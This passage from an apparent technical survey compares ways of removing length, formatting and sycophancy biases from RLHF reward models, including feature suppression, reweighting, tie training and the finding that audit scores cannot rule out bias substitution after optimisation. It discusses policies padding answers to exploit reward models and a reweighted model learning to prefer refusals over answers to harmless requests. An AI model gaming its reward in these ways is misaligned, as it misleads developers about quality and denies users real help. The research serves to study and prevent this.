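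With named features, the correction can compensate for a biased grader. Suppose padding a response by one unit of length also raises its completeness grade by 0.5, and the estimator has weights of 0 on length and 1 on the grade. The correction changes the weights to −0.4 and 0.8. Padding then adds 0.4 through the grade and subtracts 0.4 through length, so it no longer changes the estimated reward. Setting length's weight to zero would not have removed the effect of padding, because that weight was already zero.

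The next table shows the effect of padding on the reward models' accuracy on the mathematics questions, and the correlation between score and length on RewardBench2, which contains more general prompts.

| Reward model | Effect of padding, before | Effect of padding, after | Correlation with length, before | Correlation with length, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
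| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

On the mathematics questions, the correction shrinks the effect of padding for all five models. On RewardBench2, it raises the correlation with length for every model except DeBERTa, and the increase for AllenAI-Llama-8B is clearly larger than chance. Fein and colleagues regard this as expected, since the newer models had penalised verbosity and the correction gives some reward back to long answers. They may be right, but the AllenAI model's scores already rose with length on RewardBench2 before the correction. If that model penalises padding only in mathematics, the correction adds a length bias everywhere else. Because the correlation doesn't control for quality, we can't use it to tell which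 explanation is true.

A single direction applies the same correction to every prompt, so it can't repair a model that penalises padding on one task and rewards it on another. Fein and colleagues built new directions from general prompts to test the method on such prompts. In best-of-N selection, these directions left less dependence on length than calibration did.

The correction lowered average general accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction also worked for hedging, reducing the average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer to nearly zero.

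The method failed to correct sycophancy. On mathematics questions, the share of users' correct suggestions that the AllenAI model accepted fell from 96% to 28% after the correction, while the share of wrong suggestions it accepted rose from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues found that a linear classifier could barely distinguish agreement with a right answer from agreement with a wrong one in the models' activations. If the model represents the two similarly, removing a single direction cannot eliminate one and keep the other.

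### Suppressing autoencoder features and neurons

*SteerRM* describes a way to correct for formatting using the features of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers had a language model write 500 responses in two versions, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text with the same words. They then chose the 10 autoencoder features whose activation was most strongly and consistently higher in the formatted version. When the reward model scores a new response, the method sets these features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining features.

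Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose by 7.3 points on average, with gains from 3.4 to 10.3. It fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs and by about 1 on normal ones. The average gap between easy and hard pairs narrowed from 42 to 30 points, so most of the preference for style remained. Some of the remainder may be a preference for length, which RM-Bench varies along with formatting but this correction doesn't target.

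The researchers also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without an autoencoder. For a Skywork model, this cut accuracy on easy pairs from 88.9% to 20.8% and raised it on hard pairs from 47.3% to 81.5%. They conclude that effective debiasing requires the autoencoder. The comparison doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because this version subtracts the same amount from every response, formatted or not. The correction by Fein and colleagues subtracts only as much of the feature as each response contains, and it worked for length without an autoencoder.

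Suppressing features found on one model can make another less accurate. When the researchers took the 10 features from the Skywork model and suppressed them in a reward model called Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on normal ones. Style can't help on normal pairs, so the drop there means that Tulu lost information about quality.

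Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five surface features, including length and bold text, and fix each neuron at its median value. They describe this as estimating what the reward would be if two responses did not differ in these features. That interpretation holds only if the neurons carry no other information. When length and quality are correlated, a neuron that tracks length will usually track quality too, and selecting neurons by correlation doesn't show whether a neuron represents length, quality or both.

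The neuron intervention avoids the large losses seen with calibration, mostly because its effects are smaller. For GRM, it changed 1.7% of neurons, and accuracy on hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6%. For FsfairX, it changed 0.085%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.0%. When the researchers used the corrected models to label new preference pairs, GRM chose the longer response 51.7% of the time, down from 54.9%, but FsfairX still chose it about 63% of the time. On RM-Bench, the fixed penalty per character scored higher overall than the neuron intervention for both models.

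### Learning the separation during training

All of these corrections need someone to name the surface feature first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with a reward model called CausalRM. During training, it compresses the language model's final activations into two sets of numbers, a "causal" set of 128 and a "non-causal" set of 512. Four pressures shape them:

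- The score depends only on the causal set, which has to predict the preference labels.
- A second predictor tries to guess the labels from the non-causal set, while training pushes the compression to make it fail.
- The two sets together must be able to reconstruct the original activations.
- A penalty limits how much information each set can hold.

CausalRM was more accurate than a standard reward model on mathematics pairs (70.1% against 67.9%) and on new mathematics datasets (85.6% against 83.0%). To measure sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred solutions by length and took the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which was 0.03 for CausalRM. Two methods that target length explicitly were more sensitive to it. The standard deviation was 0.12 for ODIN, which gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length, and 0.09 for a penalty on differences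 in scores between length groups.

In another test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, then added it at random to both in the test data. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, and CausalRM lost 1.7.

These are good results, but the training objective doesn't explain them, because it treats anything that predicts the labels as causal. When only one response in a pair has the added phrase, that response is the preferred one 16 times out of 17, so the objective encourages the compression to put the phrase in the causal set. The second predictor makes this more likely by driving label-predicting information out of the non-causal set. The limits on information probably explain much of the improvement. Without them, accuracy on this test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, although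 accuracy on ordinary mathematics pairs also fell, by 9.7 points. Developers who use CausalRM should therefore still test it with paired edits for the features they worry about.

### When length carries real information

Longer answers are often better, so a correction that makes scores independent of length discards information about quality. This is the main objection to removing length, and it applies most directly to calibration, where Huang and colleagues assume that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. That assumption is false wherever length and quality are correlated.

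The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a reward model's score is $Q + bL$, where quality $Q$ and length $L$ both have variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and the relation between them is linear. The average score at a given length is $(\rho + b)L$. Calibration subtracts this and leaves

$$Q + bL - (\rho + b)L = Q - \rho L$$

Calibration removes the original bias $b$, but it also removes the part of quality that length predicts, so the corrected score penalises length. With $\rho = 0.6$ and normally distributed features, a perfect reward model would go from choosing the better response every time to choosing it about 80% of the time. In this case, calibration would improve the ranking only if the model's weight on length was more than about twice its weight on quality. A model that already penalises length, with a weight of −0.2, would end up at −0.6.

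Huang and colleagues reply that calibration adjusts itself, changing strongly biased models a lot and weakly biased ones only slightly. But calibration measures bias by how scores vary with length overall, which includes variation that reflects real differences in quality. The gains on RewardBench suggest that length is only weakly related to quality there, but they don't show that this is true of other prompts.

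A stronger reply is to aim for scores in which length makes no difference between equally correct answers, rather than scores that are unrelated to length. Fein and colleagues do this by estimating length's effect from pairs with the same correct answer. In the formula, this subtracts $bL$ and leaves $Q$ intact. The method depends on rewrites that keep quality fixed. If padding makes an answer worse or adds useful explanation, the correction will treat that difference in quality as bias too. Fein and colleagues also cite Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that length corrections often overshoot.

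Another reason to remove length is that a policy trained on the scores can learn to pad its responses. In the noisy-quality example, keeping length improves predictions on the original responses but makes them much worse once the policy has learned to pad. Length can therefore stay in an estimator used to rank a fixed set of responses, but there is good reason to remove it from one used to train a policy.

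Calibration also becomes more accurate in that second situation. Once length no longer correlates with quality, $\rho$ is zero, and calibrating on the policy's new responses leaves exactly $Q$. A curve fitted to the old responses would keep penalising length by 0.6. The method needs only scores and lengths, so a developer can rerun it as the policy changes.

### Choosing a method by cause

| Cause | For an estimator that can be refitted | For a finished reward model | What to avoid |
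|---|---|---|---|
| A: annotators reward length | Include length in an unpenalised fit, then set its weight to zero for scoring | Estimate the effect of length from edits that keep quality fixed, and remove only that | Leaving length out of the fit, which shifts its effect onto correlated attributes |
| B: the penalty selects length | Refit without the penalty, or penalise length more; with thousands of activations, try factor adjustment | Refit if possible, since the data already contain what is needed | Calibration, which can turn a small reward for length into a penalty |
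| C: quality is missing or noisy | Improve the grades; then drop length if a policy will train on the scores | Recalibrate on the policy's own responses once length stops tracking quality | Ranking features by predictive power, which can put length ahead of quality |

When annotators reward length and the grades are also noisy, the developer should improve the grades first. Until then, the fitted weight on length mixes the annotators' taste with information about quality, and the developer can't tell how much of it to remove. If better grades aren't available, paired edits judged by annotators can give a separate estimate of the taste for length. The developer can subtract this estimate from the fitted weight and keep the rest when ranking fixed responses, or remove length completely before training a policy.

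## Reweighting and adding preference data

Developers can also change the preference pairs instead of the features or scores. They can give some pairs more weight so that length no longer correlates with quality in the data, or add pairs of equally good responses that differ in length. Either approach works for any reward model, including one built on unnamed activations, but someone has to know which responses are better or which are equally good.

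### Balancing length against quality

Suppose we know which response in each pair is better, and the better response is the longer one in a share $p$ of pairs. If we weight those pairs by $0.5/p$ and the rest by $0.5/(1-p)$, each group counts for half the data, and knowing which response is longer doesn't help predict which is better.

Unequal weights make estimates noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs that would estimate an average with the same precision. With weights $u_i$ on $n$ pairs, it is

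$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i u_i\big)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2} = \frac{n^2}{n\left(p\,\frac{0.25}{p^2} + (1-p)\,\frac{0.25}{(1-p)^2}\right)} = 4p(1-p)\,n$$

| Share of pairs where the better response is longer | Weight on those pairs | Weight on the others | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 96% |
| 70% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.63 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 36% |
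| 95% | 0.53 | 10 | 19% |

Suppose the longer response is better in 95% of 3,200 pairs. Reweighting the data so that the 160 pairs with a shorter, better response carry half the total weight reduces the effective sample size to about 600 pairs.

These weights don't depend on how much longer or better a response is, so they usually leave some correlation between length and quality. If the differences in length and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the better response is longer in 70% of pairs, and balancing lowers the correlation only to 0.41. Some correlation remains because pairs where the better response is longer also tend to have larger differences in both length and quality.

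Making the two differences fully independent reduces the effective sample size far more than only bringing their correlation to zero. Each pair must be weighted by the probability density it would have under independence, divided by its actual density. For normal differences with a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is $\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}/(1-\rho^2)$ of the original. This is 71% at $\rho = 0.4$ and falls to zero at 0.5, because a few pairs with a much better and much shorter response would need enormous weights. Weights chosen only to bring the correlation to zero can keep up to 79% at $\rho = 0.6$.

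For the lasso, reweighting only has to reduce length's correlation with the attributes, not eliminate it. In the three-attribute example, the irrepresentable condition holds once length's correlation with each attribute falls from 0.4 to below a third. A developer can therefore reweight mildly, recheck the condition on the weighted pairs, and stop once it holds with some margin.

Reweighting can also leave a length bias within each type of prompt if length and quality are related differently across types. Suppose the better response is longer in 90% of pairs for how-to questions and in 50% for factual ones, with equal numbers of each. Weights computed on the pooled data balance the total, but the better response is then longer in 79% of the how-to pairs by weight and in 30% of the factual ones. An estimator with features for the type of request could then learn to penalise length on factual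 questions. Computing the weights separately for each type avoids this.

### Which causes balancing can fix

Balancing helps mainly with cause B, where the penalty selects length even though the features measure quality exactly. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model in the measured features, reweighting the data by those features doesn't change what an unpenalized fit converges to, only the correlations that affect which features the penalty selects. With a short list of named attributes, refitting without the penalty achieves the same thing without balancing. Balancing is more useful with thousands of activations, where such a refit may need more data than the developer has.

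For the same reason, balancing doesn't help with cause A. The annotators' preference for length at equal quality remains in the weighted data, so the estimator keeps its weight on length.

Under cause C, the result depends on what the developer balances length against. In the noisy-quality example, length has a weight of 0.59 and the grade 0.37. Balancing length against the grade leaves both weights unchanged, since length still carries information that the grade lacks. Balancing length against true quality reduces its weight to zero. This can work when quality is known for the training pairs but not for new responses, as with mathematics questions whose answers someone has checked. If no one knows the true quality, the developer can't compute the weights needed to balance the pairs.

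### Balancing against the preference label

Reweighting can balance length against the annotators' choices without quality labels, so that the chosen response is longer in half of the weighted pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from *A Long Way to Go* showing that annotators chose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. At those rates, the weights keep at least 93% of the effective sample, so the correction appears to have little downside.

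Reweighting pairs so that the chosen response is longer half the time makes the reward estimator give length a negative weight whenever longer responses really are better. Suppose the better response is longer in 80% of pairs, and annotators ignore length and choose the better response 90% of the time. The chosen response is then longer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. Balancing gives those pairs a weight of 0.68 and the others 1.92, which changes how often annotators appear to choose correctly.

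| Pairs | Better response chosen, original data | Better response chosen, after label balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 90% | 76% |
| Shorter response is better | 90% | 96% |

The weighted data look as if annotators disliked length. With each feature coded as +1 or −1 for which response has more of it, logistic regression gives quality a weight of 2.20 before and after weighting. The weight on length falls from 0 to −1.05, so the model predicts that people will choose the shorter of two equally good responses 74% of the time. In general, if the chosen response is longer in a share $q$ of pairs, label balancing lowers the weight on length by $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, regardless of why annotators chose longer responses.

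Label balancing overshoots even when annotators do reward length. If their own weight on length is 0.5, the chosen response is longer in 78% of pairs, and balancing subtracts 1.27 from that weight, leaving −0.77 when the developer wanted zero. Balancing gives the right answer only if length and quality are uncorrelated.

This may help explain why length corrections often overshoot, as Bu and colleagues found. The damage should be worst on prompts where longer answers are better. Suppose a grader can't tell two how-to answers apart, and the longer one is better in 90% of such pairs. An estimator with a negative weight on length picks the shorter one, so it picks the worse answer 90% of the time.

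### Learning the weights

Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a rule by hand. They compute how each training pair affects a reward model's performance on a benchmark, then choose weights that should change that performance in a desired direction. They used a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset:

1. Train a reward model on the unweighted pairs.
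2. Sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data well.
3. For each pair, measure whether its loss rises and falls together with the loss on each part of the benchmark across these copies. This covariance, with its sign reversed, is the pair's susceptibility, and it estimates how the benchmark loss would respond if the pair counted more.
4. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on RM-Bench's easy pairs and a lower loss on its hard ones.
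5. Solve for the smallest change in weights that should produce the target, and train a new model with those weights.

The solution can include negative weights. Wang and colleagues handle these by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, which trains the model on the opposite of the annotator's preference.

They tried one target for RM-Bench's three difficulty levels and another with separate goals for five kinds of prompt at each level. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs. The fourth column covers the easy pairs for harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

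| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Harmless requests, easy | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Weighted, 3 goals | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 76.0% |
| Weighted, 15 goals | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 94.6% | 73.1% |

With three goals, the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs shrinks from 45 points to 17. Most of the improvement on hard pairs is in chat, where accuracy rises by 36 points, while on code it rises by 0.3. But on the harmless requests, accuracy on the easy pairs drops by 44 points. Longer responses are better for these requests, because the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal.

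Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could look for the cause of the drop. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had reversed labels, so the new model had been trained to prefer a refusal to an answer in hundreds of cases. Resetting these weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and preserved the whole gain on hard pairs. Anyone using learned weights can make the same check by listing the kinds of pairs with the lowest weights.

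The weights did more than correct for length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23, and weights based on length alone performed much worse, raising accuracy on hard pairs above accuracy on easy ones. Formatting seems to have played little part, since its correlations with the weights nearly disappeared among pairs of similar length.

The target and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so the results show that the method can change scores on a chosen benchmark, but they are weaker evidence that it removes a bias. Scores fell on RewardBench2, which is more independent, although the researchers consulted it when choosing the target. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

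Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. For a linear estimator with fixed features, a developer can get a similar quantity, called an influence, from one matrix inversion. With a lasso, that calculation holds fixed the set of features with nonzero coefficients, so it can't predict when a change in the data weights will add length to that set or remove it.

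DORM, a method by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also learns weights for preference data. Wang and colleagues describe it as weighting whole datasets instead of individual pairs, to limit the effect of noisy or low-quality data. Dataset weights can't always balance length. If the better response is longer in 90% of pairs in one dataset and 60% in another, no weighting of the two can bring the share below 60%.

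### Adding ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds ties (equally good responses that differ in surface features) to the preference data and labels them at random. The training method stays the same.

Random labels might seem to add only noise, but they make any preference between the two responses costly. If the model's score gap on a tie is $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

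$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m) \approx \ln 2 + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

For a pair labeled a tie, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two predicted rewards is zero. If the responses differ only in length, that gap is the weight on length times the difference in length, so such ties act like a ridge penalty on the length weight alone. They don't directly penalize weights on accuracy, because those weights don't affect the gap.

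Moya and colleagues calculate how much the weights on spurious features shrink. Let $a$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixed data, $v$ the variance of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs and $t$ their variance in ties. If all spurious features have the same variance, and under a technical condition on how ties affect the correlations, the weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{a\,v}{a\,v + (1-a)\,t}$$

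of their original size. With 75% ordinary pairs and ties whose variance is five times as large, the factor is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375. With 10% ties it is 0.64, and with 50% it is 0.17. The weights shrink further if the spurious feature correlates with quality. For one quality attribute and one proxy with a correlation of 0.6, 25% ties give a factor of 0.28.

Moya and colleagues found nearly the same shrinkage when the two responses were only roughly tied in quality, provided they differed much more in spurious features.

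They tested tie training on the hotel benchmark described earlier, where irrelevant details such as building age track a hotel's value in the training data. Ties made up 30% of the data. In high-contrast ties, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. In low-contrast ties, the details tracked each hotel's value, so they differed little between the two hotels.

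| Training data | Correlations kept | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs, so extra data can't explain the difference between them. In a separate set of runs, accuracy under reversed correlations rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data, about half the gain when they made up 50%. In the neural-network experiment, accuracy stayed at about 25% when more ordinary data was added, but rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. Ties made little difference in that experiment when data were scarce.

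### What ties do under causes A and C

Tie training reduces the weight on length even when annotators reward it, but part of the lost weight moves to features correlated with length. In the earlier example, annotators give accuracy and clarity a weight of 1 each and length 0.5, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy. With 25% ties and a variance ratio of 5, the weight on length falls to 0.14, while accuracy's rises to 1.22 and clarity's stays at 1. With many more ties, accuracy's weight would approach 1.3, which is what it would be if the developer had left length out of the fit.

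Moya and colleagues say that moving towards this limit removes contamination from the causal weights. That is accurate when annotators ignore length, but under cause A the move distorts the balance between accuracy and clarity. When the features are named and quality is measured well, it is better to fit length and then set its weight to zero.

Under cause C, ties make the estimator less accurate on the original responses but more robust to padding. In the noisy-quality example, the same mix of ties lowers the weight on length from 0.59 to 0.17 and raises the weight on the grade from 0.37 to 0.61. The table shows the squared error before and after a policy pads its answers until length is unrelated to quality.

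| Estimator | Error on original responses | Error after padding |
|---|---|---|
| Grade and length, no ties | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Grade and length, 25% ties | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Grade alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This calculation assumes that both responses in a tie have the same grade. A developer who makes ties by padding a response should copy the original grade to the padded version. Grading both would add random differences to the ties, which would also shrink the weight on the grade.

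### Ties and the lasso

The experiments on tie training either penalized squared weights or used no penalty, and Wang and colleagues penalized squared weights mildly. None of them used a lasso, but the optimality conditions show how ties would affect one.

Ties are labeled at random, so each feature's chosen-minus-rejected difference averages zero on them. Adding ties therefore multiplies every feature's starting rate by the same factor, the share of ordinary pairs, and the order in which features enter doesn't change. The irrepresentable condition doesn't change either, because it depends on how length varies with the quality attributes, not on how much length varies in total.

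The result changes if the developer standardises the features again after adding the ties. Ties increase the typical difference in length and reduce the typical difference in each quality attribute, so rescaling increases the penalty for using length. The table shows the three-attribute example with 25% ties and a variance ratio of 5.

| | Ordinary pairs | Ties added, old scale | Ties added, standardised again |
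|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate, each attribute | 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Starting rate, length | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Irrepresentable condition (limit 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.73 |

On the old scale, length still enters first and never leaves, although its weight falls from $0.385\lambda$ to $0.12\lambda$ once the attributes are in. If the features are standardised again after ties are added, the attributes enter first and the lasso can leave length out. In this example, the condition holds once ties make up about 8% of the mixed data. Software that standardises features at every fit makes this adjustment automatically, but the benefit is lost if the features are standardised on the ordinary pairs alone and the ties are added afterwards.

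If length is a named feature, the developer can get the same result without collecting ties by raising the penalty on length by a little over 20%. Ties are more useful with unnamed activations, where no one knows which coordinates carry length. Padded and unpadded versions of the same answers differ most in those coordinates, so standardising on the mixed data raises the penalty on them. It also raises the penalty on any coordinate that carries both length and quality.

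### Finding ties that can be trusted

A false tie lowers the model's weight on a feature that matters. Suppose a developer labels pairs as ties because the responses are equally accurate, but they differ in clarity as much as ordinary pairs do. If these false ties make up 25% of the data and clarity is uncorrelated with the other features, the weight on clarity falls by a quarter.

Asking annotators which pairs are equally good doesn't remove length bias if the annotators themselves reward length. Annotators whose weight on length is half their weight on quality will call two responses equal when one is a unit longer and half a unit worse. Training on such ties pushes the model towards the same trade-off, preserving the bias. The judgement of equality has to come from another source, such as a checked answer or an edit known to preserve content.

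Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to make ties, depending on what the developer knows. Developers who know the spurious feature can edit it directly. If they only suspect certain features, such as length, style and formatting, they can rewrite responses to vary each one while keeping the content. If they suspect none, they can build pairs from responses to other prompts. The researchers leave open how to produce reliable ties automatically.

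Robust reward model training (RRM), by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), uses the last approach. It takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current prompt, since neither answers it. This takes little effort and needs no list of surface features. But the two responses will usually differ in more than surface features. One may be clearer or better argued, and labeling them a tie reduces the weight the reward model gives those qualities too. *Selective Tie Learning*, by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), notes that for this reason its theory doesn't cover such pairs.

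The harm probably depends on how the features are measured. If a grader scores accuracy and completeness against the prompt, both irrelevant responses should get the lowest grade, so the pair is close to a true tie on both features. A feature such as readability, which doesn't depend on the prompt, would still lose weight.

When there are few ties, labelling them at random can favour longer responses by chance. A developer can avoid this by adding every tie twice, once with each label.

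### Choosing which ties to add

Some ties are much more useful for training than others. If a model already gives both responses the same score, training on the pair changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning*, a paper from October 2026, proposes two ways to rank a pool of ties using a model trained on the ordinary pairs.

The more exact method estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the part of the score gaps that comes from spurious features. It accounts for how the other weights adjust when a tie is added, which can even increase the reliance on spurious features. In a test on a linear model with 500 candidate ties, the researchers added each tie separately and refitted the model, and the predicted effects were off by about 4%. The method needs gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature, which take a lot of computation for large models.

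The cheaper method keeps the ties on which the model's two scores differ most. If the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed and follow the same pattern as in ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with score gap $m$ is proportional to

$$m\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a gap of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested both methods with Llama-3.2-1B on a new version of the hotel task and on a safety dataset. In the safety data, they added blue diamond emojis so that the safer response usually had more. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The table shows accuracy when the correlation was reversed, with ties chosen at random or by score gap.

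| Task | 500 ties, random | 500 ties, largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Choosing by score gap did about as well as the influence method on hotels and better on emojis. Accuracy under reversed correlations could also rise because a model had learned the opposite shortcut, so the researchers ran another test in which the irrelevant details carried no information. The selected ties also did better on that test, with 92.9% against 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% against 77.5% on emojis. When the original correlation still held on the emoji task, using all the ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%.

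In these tests, training restarted from the original language model after the ties had been chosen. Continuing to train the existing model worked better with 100 ties but much worse with 2,000. On hotels, the model with continued training reached 80.2% under reversed correlations, compared with 95.3% for the restarted model, and its scores became slightly more sensitive to the irrelevant details than before. For a linear estimator, the starting point makes no difference because both methods lead to the same weights.

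When length is a named feature, choosing ties by score gap just picks the pairs with the largest difference in length, because the gap on a tie that differs only in length is proportional to that difference. If a lasso has already given length a weight of zero, all these gaps are zero and the method can't rank the pairs. The method is more useful for an estimator on activations, where padding may change the score much more for some answers than for others.

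However, choosing by score gap also favours false ties. If an edit accidentally removes a key step from an answer, a good reward model will score the two versions very differently, and the pair will rank near the top. The experiments couldn't show this problem, because their edits preserved quality by construction. When a language model writes the edits, someone should read the top-ranked pairs before adding them and discard any whose content has changed.

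## Testing a correction after optimisation

A corrected reward model can pass its evaluation and still give misleading rewards when used to train a policy. Most evaluations use a fixed set of responses, but training changes which responses the policy produces.

### The next proxy in line

If a developer removes length from the feature list, the lasso may next add another proxy to account for the part of the reward that length used to explain.

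We can add a count of bold markers to the noisy-quality example. This count has a correlation of 0.75 with true quality, slightly above the grade's 0.71, and is related to length only through quality. If we remove length from the candidate features, the bold count enters the model first, at $\lambda = 0.75$, and is the only feature in it until $\lambda$ falls to 0.66. The table shows the weights without a penalty.

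| Feature | Weight with length on the list | Weight with length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.44 | – |
| Bold text | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Grade | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Padding a response no longer changes its score, so the estimator passes a test for length bias. But the weight on bold text has risen by 54%. The developer could instead fit all three features and then set length's weight to zero, which leaves the weight on bold text at 0.34. Even then, a policy that no longer gains reward from length may produce responses with more of some other feature.

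In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study this problem for reward models in general. They call a correction reward bias substitution when it reduces reliance on one proxy but moves the policy along another, without improving the true reward. Their argument depends on the difference between the audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution. The audit distribution is the fixed set of responses on which developers evaluate a reward model, such as the pairs in RM-Bench. The policy-induced distribution is what a model writes after being optimised against the reward model.

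### Reliance and the possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's linear reliance on a list of features $\phi$ by regressing its scores $r$ on them:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r]$$

The simplest correction for length subtracts $g_L\phi_L$ from every score, where $\phi_L$ is the length feature and $g_L$ is the reliance on length, measured on the audit distribution. This makes the reliance on length exactly zero on that distribution and leaves the reliance on every other feature unchanged. The corrected scores therefore always pass an audit for length bias on the same distribution.

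The test of the correction compares a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the corrected scores. The outcome depends on how the two policies differ in average true reward and in their averages on the other proxies.

| Average true reward | Other proxies unchanged | Another proxy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
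| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer used to estimate the score's reliance on length. In one simulation, the score includes the square of length, so it falls with length among very short responses and rises among longer ones. An audit of mostly short responses estimated the reliance at −1.40, while an audit centred on the average length estimated it at +1.00. Subtracting the negative estimate added a reward for length, and the true reward rose by 0.14. Subtracting the positive estimate penalised length, and the true reward fell by 0.10 with the same starting model.

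### Why audit scores can't settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates and accuracy with style held fixed. It holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the audit.

The proof keeps the audit, the reward model and the correction the same and changes only the starting model. Responses have three features: length, a second proxy such as confidence, and quality. The true reward is quality, the reward model adds up all three features, and the correction removes length. In each starting model the features follow a normal distribution with variance 1, but their correlations differ. When developers train with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, removing a weight $w_L$ on length changes the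 average of feature $j$ by

$$-\frac{\rho_{jL}\,w_L}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{jL}$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and length in the starting model's responses. The table gives the results for four starting models with $w_L = \beta = 1$.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
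| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses and their scores are identical in all four cases, so every audit score is identical too.

The case is labelled substitution even though confidence falls, because the definition counts a change in either direction. Few people would call a fall in confidence trading one bias for another. The proof is easy to repair by assuming that longer responses from the starting model are less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. Confidence then rises by 0.5, and the rest of the argument still works.

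The reward model's weight on confidence doesn't appear in the formula. Removing a reward for length can therefore make a policy more confident even if the reward model gives confidence no weight, because the starting model's shorter responses are more confident. Quality falls for a similar reason where it correlates with length, because rewarding length had also been raising quality.

The theorem shows that such starting models can exist, but not how often audit scores mislead in practice. It also requires the audit responses to come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, a developer who knows $\beta$ can estimate the trained policy's averages without training, by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works only for light training. If scores are normally distributed and the trained policy has a KL divergence of $D$ from the starting model,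 the effective sample size is $e^{-2D}$ times the original, which is 14% at $D = 1$ and less than 0.005% at $D = 5$.

A correction can also change the spread of the scores, which rankings don't show. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. If a correction halves the spread, the policy stays closer to its starting point, and some proxies may change for that reason alone.

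### What is enough to settle it

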